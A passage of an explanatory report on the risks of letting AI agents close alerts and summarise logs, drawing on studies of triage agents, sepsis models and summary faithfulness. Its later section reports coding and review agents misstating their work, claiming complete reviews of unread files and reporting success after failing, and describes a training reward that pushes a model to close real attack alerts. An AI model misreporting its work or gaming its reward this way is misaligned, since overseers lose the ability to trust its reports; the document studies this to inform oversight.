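| Disk warnings spoiled each day, out of 40 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Disparity ratio for disk warnings | 1 | 50 |
| Cost a day | $298 | $10,000 |
| Cost over 180 days | About $54,000 | $1.8 million |

Accuracy hides the difference because common events dominate the average. An agent that got every disk warning wrong and everything else right would still be 98% accurate. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) makes the same point about simulated survey respondents and recommends reporting results for the worst group next to the average.

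Real systems do make errors in clusters. In the Japanese study, two systems were about 98% accurate overall, and their errors clustered in rare types of verb. *LogNEO* (Eje, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a case closer to the disk example. Its detector caught 98.5% of the abnormal sequences in a standard set of file-system logs, but most of the misses the researchers inspected were a single kind of disk failure.

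Repeated warnings reduce the harm from random errors but not from systematic ones. A failing disk often produces several warnings. If an agent misses each warning with a 1% chance, independently of the others, it misses three in a row once in a million times. Random errors are therefore often harmless, because the agent will probably catch the next warning. But if the agent misreads every warning from one disk model, more warnings don't help.

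The same problem limits comparisons between sources. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) builds databases of material properties from published papers and compares the papers to find mistakes. This can catch a random misreading, because values from other papers outnumber it, but a systematic error recurs and can pull the consensus towards the wrong value.

Manoj and colleagues also found that the way people use data can make them more likely to encounter its errors. In their controlled test, 89% of the twenty largest values in the uncleaned data were wrong, so anyone searching for the best material would encounter the errors first. Prioritizing by urgency can instead hide errors, because an engineer who starts with the most urgent alerts may never reach one that the agent has wrongly marked as minor.

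Systematic errors are easier to fix than random ones. According to *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), systematic errors share a cause, so one change to a dictionary, a rule or the training examples can remove many at once. Random errors have no single cause, and a team may have to accept them as the limit of what its system can do.

A systematic error that someone finds quickly can therefore do less harm than random errors that persist. In the disk example, evenly spread errors spoil 146 disk warnings a year. Concentrated errors spoil that many in a little over a week, but only 40 if someone fixes the cause within two days. The people who decide whether an agent may run alone should care less about its average accuracy than about how soon they would notice a concentrated error. Noticing one quickly usually requires sampling each type of event separately.

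### Why errors repeat

One common cause is a change in the data the agent reads. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) lists columns that their owners rename, drop or change to another data type, often without telling the people who use them. The symptoms tend to appear several steps away from the change. Some vendors give notice. Cloudflare (2023), for example, announced new names for fields in its web request logs and a timeline for the switch. Even then, someone has to read the notice and update every program that uses the old names.

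A program may keep running when it can't find a field. Axoflow's *When Your Parser Breaks* describes a new version of Palo Alto Networks' firewall software that added seven log fields and replaced two others. A parser (a program that splits log lines into fields) written for the old version would read the wrong columns without raising an alarm. Axoflow sells log management tools, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger, but the mechanism is plausible.

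A language model often receives only what a fixed parser passes on, so a renamed field can cause errors even though the model might have handled the new name better than the parser. If someone renames the field that counts disk errors, the parser may pass on an empty value, and the agent may treat that as zero errors. It would then label every failing disk as healthy from the day of the change.

New event types cause a similar problem. *ADALog* (2025) notes that log analysis built on parsing tends to fail when log formats change or new ones appear. The detector that Eje and colleagues built learns what normal sequences look like and flags anything unexpected. Rare but valid events caused most of its false alarms, which are annoying but visible. An agent that has to choose from a fixed list of labels will instead put a new event under whichever label seems closest. If that label is "routine",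 every event of that type will be treated as routine, and nobody will get a false alarm that might prompt them to check.

Different models' errors are correlated, so a second model will catch fewer of the first one's mistakes than their separate error rates suggest. If two models each missed 1% of problems, both would miss the same problem once in 10,000 times only if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company tended to agree more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

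*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasts, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. GPT-4o is an old model, and exam questions and forecasts are not much like log entries. But Kim and colleagues found that better models share more errors, so there is little reason to expect newer models' errors to be independent.

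The problem is probably worst when an organisation uses one model for everything. The same model may label a disk warning as routine, review that label and write the morning summary, and it could misread the same line all three times. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks wrong answers as correct when it would have given them itself. A company that measures its agent's accuracy this way may get 99% partly because the judge and the agent make the same mistakes.

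Past labels can also mislead an agent. A company might train or test its agent on five years of old alerts, treating what the engineers did with each one as the correct answer. If the engineers grew tired of a noisy rack of servers and closed its disk alerts without looking, the records will list many disk warnings as needing no action. This is the apple-tasting problem again, since nobody checked which of the closed alerts were real. An agent that learns from these records will close similar alerts, and a test against the same records will count those decisions as correct.

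## Letting a system raise alerts and letting it close them

An agent that has learned from tired engineers to close disk alerts does harm only if it has permission to close them. Organisations often grant that permission together with permission to raise alerts, because both fall under triage and affect the same queue. Deciding on them separately makes more sense, because raising extra alerts is much less risky than closing alerts.

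### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's systems produce 10,000 events a day, of which 10 are real problems. A detector flags 90% of the real problems and 1% of the harmless events. It raises 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so its precision is about 8%, even though it labels 99% of all events correctly. In general,

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

- r is the recall, the share of real problems that the detector flags (here 0.9).
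- b is the base rate (0.001).
- f is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless events that the detector flags (0.01).

Better recall hardly helps, because a detector that caught all 10 problems would still have a precision of only 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision to 47%. For half its alerts to be correct, the detector could flag no more than about one harmless event in 1,100. Few detectors are that good at recognising harmless events, so most alerts are false when problems are this rare.

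If each alert takes five minutes to check, the 109 alerts take about nine hours a day, which is more than one person's shift.

Estimates of how many security alerts are false vary widely. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), a paper on triage agents for security teams, cites research that puts the share near 99% and industry reports that put it at 40–45%. The 99% figure comes from a qualitative study of analysts' views, not a count of alerts. Some of the gap may also come from different definitions of a false alert. If a rule for unusual scripts flags one that an administrator ran, the rule has worked as intended, but the analyst who checks the alert finds nothing wrong.

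### How false alarms use up attention

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) counts only the attacks a security team would find before working through a fixed number of false alarms a day. In tests on a simulated company of 200 people, simple rules that match known bad patterns found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. A team that could deal with only ten false alarms a day would have found none of the attacks. When Canale made the simulated company ten times larger, the share of attacks that one of the better detectors found within that limit fell from 62% to 32%. Computing power cost little throughout, but there were too few people to read the alerts.

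This count assumes that people work carefully until they reach their limit and then stop. They may pay less attention well before that, which is what "alert fatigue" usually means. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, measured it in 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The data are from 2010 to 2013, but few studies have tested the idea so directly. The software typically gave each clinician more than 4,000 reminders a year about vaccines, screening and tests, and the clinicians accepted about a fifth of them.

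Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference. Clinicians also did not tire of a reminder just because it had been in use for months, at least for the six new ones that Ancker and colleagues could follow over time. This suggests that sending the same alert less often would help more than redesigning it to look new.

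The study is observational, and one result doesn't fit. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more of their reminders, not fewer.

People can also have good reasons to dismiss an alert. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, warns that the dismissal rate alone doesn't measure fatigue, because a dismissed alert may be a duplicate or a known exception. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians became more likely to override warnings about certain painkillers with each additional warning, but the software also sent warnings for repeat prescriptions, when the patient might already have taken the drug without trouble. Similarly, if an engineer dismisses the same disk alert five times, the records don't show whether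 the engineer is tired or knows that the disk is in a test machine.

Evidence from hospitals on frequent alerts is still fairly negative overall. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors, of which 30 found mainly negative effects and 14 mainly positive ones. Some staff ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and some switched alarms off. An agent that may raise alerts without approval therefore needs a limit on how many it sends and a rule that merges repeated alerts about the same fault.

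### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

A widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, produced mostly false alarms. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released the model in 2018. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. It raised alerts in 18% of the stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without, was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5.

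Epic had reported much better figures. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes to decide who had sepsis, a definition he thought too imprecise to be useful to hospitals. A vendor and an independent team can disagree about a detector's accuracy because they disagree about what it should detect.

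Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in live use on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, this time in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and it beat the first version at every site. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

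A good AUC doesn't guarantee good precision, because AUC doesn't account for the base rate. When the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, precision ranged from 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. At the Michigan site, 4.1% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis and the model flagged 17% of those who didn't, which gives a precision of 13% by the formula above. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, only 1.8% had sepsis, but precision was higher, at 20%, because the model flagged just 4% of the others.

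These figures count each patient once, although the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. To catch one patient who will develop sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. Silencing further alerts about a patient for eight hours would cut this number considerably, but Wong and colleagues found that most of the remaining alerts would still be false.

The absence of an alert can also mislead people. At each site, between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases met the criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's scores at that stage, and the researchers left these patients out of the accuracy figures. But a nurse may not be able to tell a patient with no usable score from one with a low score. A detector that can only raise alerts should therefore also report when it has too little data to give a reliable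 result.

A hospital can still benefit from a model that misses 40% of sepsis cases, because doctors keep looking for sepsis themselves and the model may warn them earlier. The same model would be dangerous if the hospital used a low score to cancel a test that a doctor had requested, because a miss could then stop the test that would have caught the sepsis.

### What closing alerts does to the queue

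In the example at the start of the section, the detector sends people 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones a day. Suppose an agent then triages the queue and closes 90% of the false alerts and a third of the true ones.

| | Detector alone | After the agent closes alerts |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 100 | 10 |
| True alerts | 9 | 6 |
| Precision | 8% | 38% |
| Time to check them, at 5 minutes each | 9 hours | 80 minutes |
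| Real problems that reach a person, out of 10 | 9 | 6 |

The people who work the queue will probably be pleased, because they have far fewer alerts and more than a third of them are real. They can't see the three real incidents that the agent closed. Someone who checked a random sample of 20 of the 93 closed alerts would miss all three about half the time.

Closing an alert without checking it makes sense only if the chance that it is real, multiplied by the cost of missing it, is less than the cost of checking it. If a check costs $5 and a missed incident costs $500, the agent should close only alerts with less than a 1% chance of being real. The alerts it closes here have a 3% chance on average, so each day it saves $465 in checks and loses $1,500 in missed incidents. It would break even if a missed incident cost $155.

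This comparison is unfair to the agent if people are less reliable than the table assumes. A tired team facing 109 alerts a day might overlook three of the nine real ones anyway, in which case letting the agent close alerts would lose no more real ones and would save nearly eight hours. This is the best argument for letting an agent close alerts, and the evidence on alert fatigue makes it plausible. But an alert that a person overlooks stays open, so a colleague may find it the next morning, whereas usually nobody will find one that the agent has closed. Human errors are also less likely to be systematic, since people who skim a long queue probably overlook different alerts on different days.

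### How agents investigate before they close

The assumption that an agent closes a third of the true alerts is, if anything, generous. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of building a triage agent on a benchmark called ALERT-BENCH. The benchmark replays four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through software that security teams use to collect and search logs. The agent starts with a single alert, decides what to search for, and either escalates the alert to a person or closes it. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 came from the attack.

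The five approaches closed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The simplest, which made up to three searches and then decided, did best. The others searched for longer, took a majority vote of three investigations, or had the model review its own work. The worst approach used more than six times as much text per alert as the simplest. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so a current model might do better.

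Judging by its published scores, the simplest approach sent about 135 alerts to people, and only about one was harmless. An analyst who saw only those alerts would think the agent was excellent, because they wouldn't see the other 91 attack alerts, which it had closed.

Across the five approaches, 211 of the 602 wrongly closed attack alerts came from investigations that had found no records. One of the approaches, ReAct, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one of its searches returned something.

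An empty result shows only that one search found nothing. The agent may have searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine, or used a field name that had changed. Some attacks may also leave few traces, which would make them harder to find and judge, so the empty searches may not have caused all of these mistakes. But the agents took finding no records as evidence that nothing was wrong. They were usually right to close the alert because harmless alerts are so common, and 937 investigations that found no records ended in correct closures.

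Tsegai and colleagues also found that most of the approaches gathered less evidence before closing alerts than before escalating them. ReAct averaged 1.24 searches that returned results before escalating an alert and 0.92 before closing one. Closing an alert should take more evidence, because a wrong closure is harder to catch than a wrong escalation.

Asking the model to review its own decisions made them less accurate overall. One review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. Another, in which the model wrote and answered checking questions, corrected 25 and made 132 wrong, and the number of attack alerts it escalated fell from 121 to 67. With the first method, the model made most of its changes without any new records, so it was mostly reinterpreting what it had already seen.

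The five approaches often missed different alerts, even though they used the same model. Of the 225 attack alerts, 26 were missed by all five. A company that ran all five and escalated every alert that at least one of them flagged would have caught the other 199, or 88%. People would have had to check 342 alerts (27% of the original queue), 143 of them harmless. This is probably better than using any one of the five alone. A majority vote would miss any attack that only one or two of the five caught.

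### Requiring stronger evidence to close

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert. To close one, it needs positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or a search thorough enough to justify closing. The system treats a search that finds nothing as a gap in the evidence.

One model investigates and proposes a decision. A second model looks for evidence that contradicts the proposal and for gaps in the search. It receives the evidence but not the first model's reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat it. A third model decides or requests more searches. Every search result and decision goes into a record that the models can add to but not overwrite.

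On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA closed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. Attack alerts made up 18% of the sample, and only about 12 of the 230 escalated alerts were harmless, so escalation created little unnecessary work for people. AIDA now made more than twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. It cost about 11 cents per alert, far less than five minutes of an engineer's time.

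The low miss rate seems to come mostly from how the investigating model searched, so the three-model design is probably not the main reason for the improvement. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the investigating model alone caught 92.6% of attack alerts, the same share as the full system, while using less than a fifth as much text. In the main test, the deciding model overruled it 31 times, each time stopping a false alarm. The deciding model never kept open an attack alert that the investigating model would have closed. Tsegai and colleagues had also adjusted the system's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording, which may have given it an advantage.

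Results depend heavily on the model. With the same instructions, one small open model matched GPT-4.1, while a much larger one caught only 61% of the attack alerts and another small one caught 9%. A company that copies the design but uses a different model can't assume it will get the same result, and an update from its vendor could also change the result.

Another weakness of the benchmark is that its attack alerts are so similar. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. An instruction to escalate everything from those two rules would have missed only 5 attack alerts, fewer than AIDA missed, with no false alarms. Nobody could have chosen that instruction without knowing which alerts were attacks, and on most networks a broken link or a badly written program can also cause web-server errors. The miss rates therefore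 mostly measure how well an agent handles one kind of alert, and an agent that misread web-server errors would close nearly all the attack alerts.

Good results on the common kind of alert can also hide failures on rare kinds. AIDA missed all three alerts from a stage in which the attacker scanned for services, and one of the two from a stage in which the attacker gained extra permissions. Five alerts are too few to support a conclusion, as Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge, but a miss rate of 3.1% is very little guide to how AIDA handles such rare alerts. Results on a second recording with more varied attacks were more encouraging. AIDA missed only 1 of about 20 attack alerts, after a search that returned nothing except the alert itself.

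### Closed alerts and lost attacks

If a model closes 40% of the alerts from an attack, an analyst who receives the other 60% will probably still find the attacker. Canale therefore counts an attack as lost only if the model closes every alert about it.

In one simulated two-day run, the detection stage found 39 of 73 attacks, with 32.7 false positives a day. Canale then had a language model read every alert and close those it judged harmless. With either of two Gemini models, false positives fell by about 90%, to roughly three a day. But the smaller model also closed the alerts for 17 of the 39 detected attacks (44%), and the larger one, Gemini 4, closed the alerts for 12 (31%). Despite these losses, the queue's precision, which is the measure most people would look at, rose from 57% to 88%.

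It helped somewhat to let the model close an alert only when it was very confident and the alert's risk score was not too high. For the smaller model, this recovered 6 of the 17 lost attacks but added 4.6 false positives a day.

Canale got much better results from a complete pipeline that limits in advance which alerts the model may decide. The pipeline keeps a risk score between 0 and 1 for each person, device or account. A new signal with weight w changes the score r to

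1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Two signals with a weight of 0.7 therefore give a score of 0.91. Signals from rules that fire often get less weight, and scores halve every six hours. No language model takes part in this calculation. Fixed rules then decide who sees the alert:

- Rare, severe signals go straight to people.
- Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more also go to people, and the model never sees them.
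- The model reads the rest and may close an alert only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9.

| Test | Attacks that reached people | False positives a day | Detected attacks erased by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads every alert, one run | 30–37% | 2.7–3.3 | 12–17 of 39 |
| Fixed rules first, three simulated runs | 61% | 5.8 | 0 of the 25 it could decide |
| Fixed rules first, three fresh runs | 57% | 5.8 | 4 |

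In the first three runs, the detection stage found 127 of 209 attacks. The fixed rules sent 102 of these to people regardless of the model's verdict, leaving 25 for Gemini 4 to decide. It erased none of them. On three new runs that Canale generated after settling the design, it erased four. That isn't surprising, because a model that erases 11% of such attacks would still erase none in 25 independent cases about one time in twenty.

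Gemini 4 also closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack. It still got a perfect score because another alert about each of those attacks was left open, as the pipeline tends to raise alerts on every account and device that an attack touches. A company that wants an agent to close disk alerts could copy this by making sure that the disk and the file system each raise their own alert, and that the agent can't close both. If a fault produces only one alert and the agent closes it by mistake, the fault is missed.

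Besides the fixed rules, the complete pipeline had a better detection stage than the earlier run, and this mattered more than anything else Canale varied. On one run, Gemini 4 kept 37% of attacks when it came after the simpler detector and 67% when it came after the better one, with the same number of false positives.

Rules about closing alerts cannot help when the detector never raises one. Of the 209 attacks, 81 belonged to types that Canale had written after tuning the detection rules. The pipeline found only 14 of these (17%), compared with 113 of the 128 attacks of familiar types (88%). It missed the others of the new types because the tuned rules failed to catch them, not because the model erased them.

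Canale's simulation is easier than a real company's network in some ways, because every system keeps logs and attacks are far more common, at about 49 a day for 200 people. It also tests an architecture that Canale had proposed. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the pipelines found the staged attacks only once while keeping false alarms to a tolerable number. The finding that a model allowed to close any alert dismisses many attacks is probably more reliable than the exact figures for the fixed rules, because Tsegai and colleagues found much the same thing with different data and a different model.

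### Confidence and training

The rule that a model must be at least 90% confident to close an alert works only if the model's stated confidence is accurate. Canale also trained small models to do the triage, and all of them stated a confidence of exactly 0.9 in every answer because every training example had used that number. As a result, the rule never stopped them from closing an alert. One of these models erased 15 of the 25 attacks that Gemini 4 had kept. The risk score still worked because it didn't depend on what the model reported. Canale suggests calculating confidence outside the model's text and checking it against alerts with known answers, but did not test this.

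Training can also make a model close alerts too readily. Canale used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, and scored the main decision as follows.

| | Harmless alert | Real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Close | +1 | −1 |
| Send to a person for review | 0 | +0.5 |

If the chance that an alert is real is p, the average reward is 1 − 2p for closing it and 0.5p for sending it for review, so closing earns more whenever p is below 0.4. A model that maximised this reward would close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack, which hardly any security team would want. With the costs in the earlier example, the limit for closing an alert was 1%.

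Each reward looks reasonable on its own, and seeing the problem takes some algebra. Before this training, the model closed 36% of alerts from attack types it had never seen. Afterwards it closed between 43% and 86%, depending on the run. Canale thinks the reward explains the increase but couldn't confirm it. A larger penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results, while more training on labelled examples brought the figure down to 13%. A company that rewards its agent, its vendor or its staff for a short queue creates a similar incentive.

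### Figures from working security teams

Neither of these studies shows what happens when an agent closes alerts in a real company. *CORTEX* comes closer, because it tests a triage system on several thousand investigations from working security teams. Wei and colleagues, several of whom work for the security company Fluency Security, report that their system of cooperating agents had a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools.

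That figure is hard to interpret. The paper calculates the rate on alerts that the system labelled as needing no action when the correct label was different. Read literally, this is a rate of wrong closures, which most people would call false negatives, and up to one closed alert in seven would have needed action. If the figure instead measures false alarms in the usual sense, it shows that the queue got cleaner but not how many real incidents the system closed. The paper lists recall on alerts that needed action among its measures, but the results table omits it.

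Other companies sell agents that they say can investigate every alert from start to finish, much faster than people can. Wei and colleagues also mention a system called AACT, which closes harmless alerts by imitating analysts' past decisions and reportedly misses few real problems. If the test behind that result treats the analysts' decisions as correct, it can't count real problems that they closed by mistake.

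The sepsis model is a useful comparison because independent researchers tested both versions in hospitals and published the precision as well as the AUC. For an agent that closes alerts, the equivalent figure to ask a vendor for is the share of real incidents it closed, broken down by alert type, with real incidents identified by someone who investigated the alerts without seeing the agent's decisions. A reduction in alerts or analysts' hours doesn't replace this figure, since an agent that closed everything would do best on both.

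A company can also measure this itself before it lets the agent close anything. When the four health systems switched to the new sepsis model, they kept the old one running so that it produced scores but no alerts. A triage agent can run the same way, recording which alerts it would have closed while people still work the whole queue. In the example with 10 real problems a day, a month of this would give about 270 true alerts to compare with the agent's decisions. That is enough to detect an agent that closes a third of them, but not enough to show much about how it handles a kind of fault that occurs twice a year.

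## Letting a system write summaries that people read instead of the source

An agent that condenses twelve overnight incident reports into five lines is doing triage, though few people would call it that, because it decides what readers never look at. If it leaves out a fault, the mistake is harder to find than a wrongly closed alert, which someone can sample later, because there is usually no list of what the summary dropped.

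A poor rule about what to include in a summary can cause the same omission every day. Suppose someone tells the agent to list only confirmed problems. A failing disk may produce weeks of suspicious readings before anyone confirms a fault, so each morning's summary will leave out the disks that most need attention.

### Four errors in one incident report

Take a hypothetical report from a night shift:

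> Disk 7 logged 16 read errors at 02:10. The night technician suspected a loose cable and reseated it. The errors stopped, but 4 more appeared at 03:40. The manufacturer has not replied yet. Disk 9, which holds the only other copy of the data, is two weeks overdue for its integrity check.

An agent summarises it for the morning meeting:

> Disk 7 logged 16 read errors overnight. The manufacturer traced them to a loose cable, and reseating it fixed the problem.

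| Error | In the report | In the summary | Could a reader notice without the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Disk 9's check is overdue | Nothing | Only by already knowing to ask about disk 9 |
| Overstatement | The errors stopped, then 4 more appeared | Reseating the cable fixed the problem | Only if another alert about disk 7 arrives |
| Wrong attribution | The technician suggested the cable | The manufacturer found the cause | Only by knowing that the manufacturer has not replied |
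| Changed certainty | The technician suspected a loose cable | The cause was a loose cable | Hardly ever |

Most people would not question the summary, because it is short, consistent and plausible, though a suspicious reader might wonder how a manufacturer diagnosed a cable in the middle of the night. The errors also support each other. They give the manager a cause, a repair and an expert who vouches for both, so the manager has no reason to ask whether the other copy of the data is safe.

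Omission is the hardest of the four to notice. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that missing information leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. Every sentence can be true even when the summary leaves out a condition that would change its meaning.

### How often summaries change the meaning

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a result: applying it to a whole category instead of the people studied, changing it from past to present tense, and turning it into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20% contained at least one such generalisation. In summaries by ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B, the share was between 46% and 93%, depending on the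 model and the prompt. It was lower for Claude models, at 19% to 40%.

Human experts who summarised full medical articles for a journal's digest did not broaden the conclusions significantly. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times higher in models' summaries of the same articles than in the experts' summaries. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary.

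Some of these changes are harmless. Peters and Chin-Yee used the original wording as the standard and did not judge whether the evidence justified a broader claim. But a change of tense can matter a great deal in an incident summary. If "restarting the server cleared the error" becomes "restarting the server clears the error", a description of one night becomes advice, and the next engineer may follow it on a server with a different fault.

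All the models in that study date from March 2025 or earlier. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested newer ones on sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. A separate model judged whether the original or the rewritten sentence sounded more certain, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the degree of certainty in 56% of the scientific findings it rewrote as newspaper copy, and GPT-5.4 did so in 46%. When the models only paraphrased radiology sentences, the figures were 27% and 19%, and both raised certainty more often than they lowered it. In the news task, GPT-5.4 lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

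Most of that work concerns rewriting single sentences. In tests on whole documents, including summarising, five smaller models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in academic abstracts, and raised it at least three times as often as they lowered it. For radiology reports, they changed 2% to 5%. The lower range may be the better guide for incident reports, which are probably closer to radiology reports because both describe one particular case. These figures are rough, because human annotators often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded more certain, and Belem and colleagues have not yet fully validated the whole-document measure against human judgments.

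Small changes can build up when summaries are based on other summaries. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% had become more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A company that turns shift reports into daily, weekly and monthly summaries creates a similar chain. Reports based on calls or chats may change most at the first step, because people on calls often say "I think" and "maybe". *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that condensing the transcripts tended to remove such hedges.

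Better instructions help a little. Adding three instructions, including one to preserve certainty, reduced the share of news rewrites that altered certainty from 64% to 42% on average, and left increases and decreases in certainty roughly balanced. That balance would help an analyst who counts confirmed causes over a year, because the errors would partly cancel out, but it does much less for a manager who acts on a single summary. Advice about settings, such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, is even less reliable. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer overgeneralisations when they set temperature to zero, but Belem and colleagues found that removing the randomness made certainty errors more common.

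Readers may miss these errors partly because the summaries read so well. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people rate summaries by humans and by five recent models without knowing who or what had written them. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the humans for coherence. These gaps are small, and few companies would pay someone to summarise every night's logs carefully, so the realistic alternative is often no summary. But someone who reads only the summary can judge its coherence but not its faithfulness to the source.

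### Counting what is missing

Medicine has some of the best evidence on omissions. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patients' charts, in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions, or about one for every three summaries, and only 5 statements the chart did not support.

Lin and colleagues found far more omissions in their own test. For each of 25 hospital stays, they gave two clinicians a summary by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full notes and a list of ten sentences that the summary might have wrongly left out. On average, at least one clinician agreed that 5.6 of the ten were wrongly left out. The two sets of summaries came from different systems and served different purposes, and a short explanation next to each sentence may have made the clinicians more inclined to agree. Still, people probably find many more omissions when they check a list of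 candidates than when they have to think of what might be missing.

Unsupported claims can be a bigger problem than omissions. They were the worst weakness in *Faithful by Design* (2026), where a single annotator scored 51 pairs of clinical trial summaries. A company therefore needs to count the errors in its own summaries by type. A vendor's overall score doesn't give this breakdown because, as *CHI* (2026) explains, such scores count three wrong names the same as three wrong numbers.

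### Agents' reports on their own work

Agents also summarise their own work, and a person may read only the summary before accepting the work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the session records. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence.

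They also examined 339 claims that agents retracted after a user objected, and 69% of these overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another reported a fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check had passed on the previous version. In both cases, the agent could have shown a manager real test or health check results to support a misleading report. Resolving a dispute took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time, not counting the time the user spent reading and checking.

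In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% of users' reports of agent failures involved an agent misstating what it had done. The real share could be higher, since users can't report a misstatement they haven't noticed. One user discovered only later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged, despite reporting otherwise.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoided this problem by checking the agents' tool calls. They hid defects in sets of files and asked twelve models to review the files. A file counted as read if the agent had read even one distinctive line of it, yet in 68% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file unread.

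| Agent's report | Share of incomplete runs | Hidden defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 53% | 58% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27% | 42% |
| Admitted the gap | 20% | 77% |

Agents that opened every file missed 32% of the defects. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed the most, but their readers knew the review was unfinished. More capable models from the same company were no more likely to admit a gap.

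These rates are high partly by design. Smyth and colleagues built large, tangled sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying the figures to every task. But an agent that summarises a night's logs from dozens of systems has a similar job, and "no problems found" could mean it never opened the log that showed the problem.

Agents may also claim success after failing outright. Smyth and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers made tasks impossible by breaking tools or removing files. The agents hid the obstacle and reported success. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards convincing reports because graders can't always tell whether the work behind them is complete. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model and began training models with rewards for admitting failure. Its later GPT-5.6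 models still gave misleading reports on 94% of the reviews they left incomplete in this test. Such a report can do further damage if other agents later treat it as a record of what happened.

### Trusted names and confidential sources

Apple's AI summaries of phone notifications, a consumer product rather than an internal tool, show how easily people can take a short summary as fact. In December 2024, one summary under the BBC's name contained the false claim that a murder suspect had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this and complained. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025.

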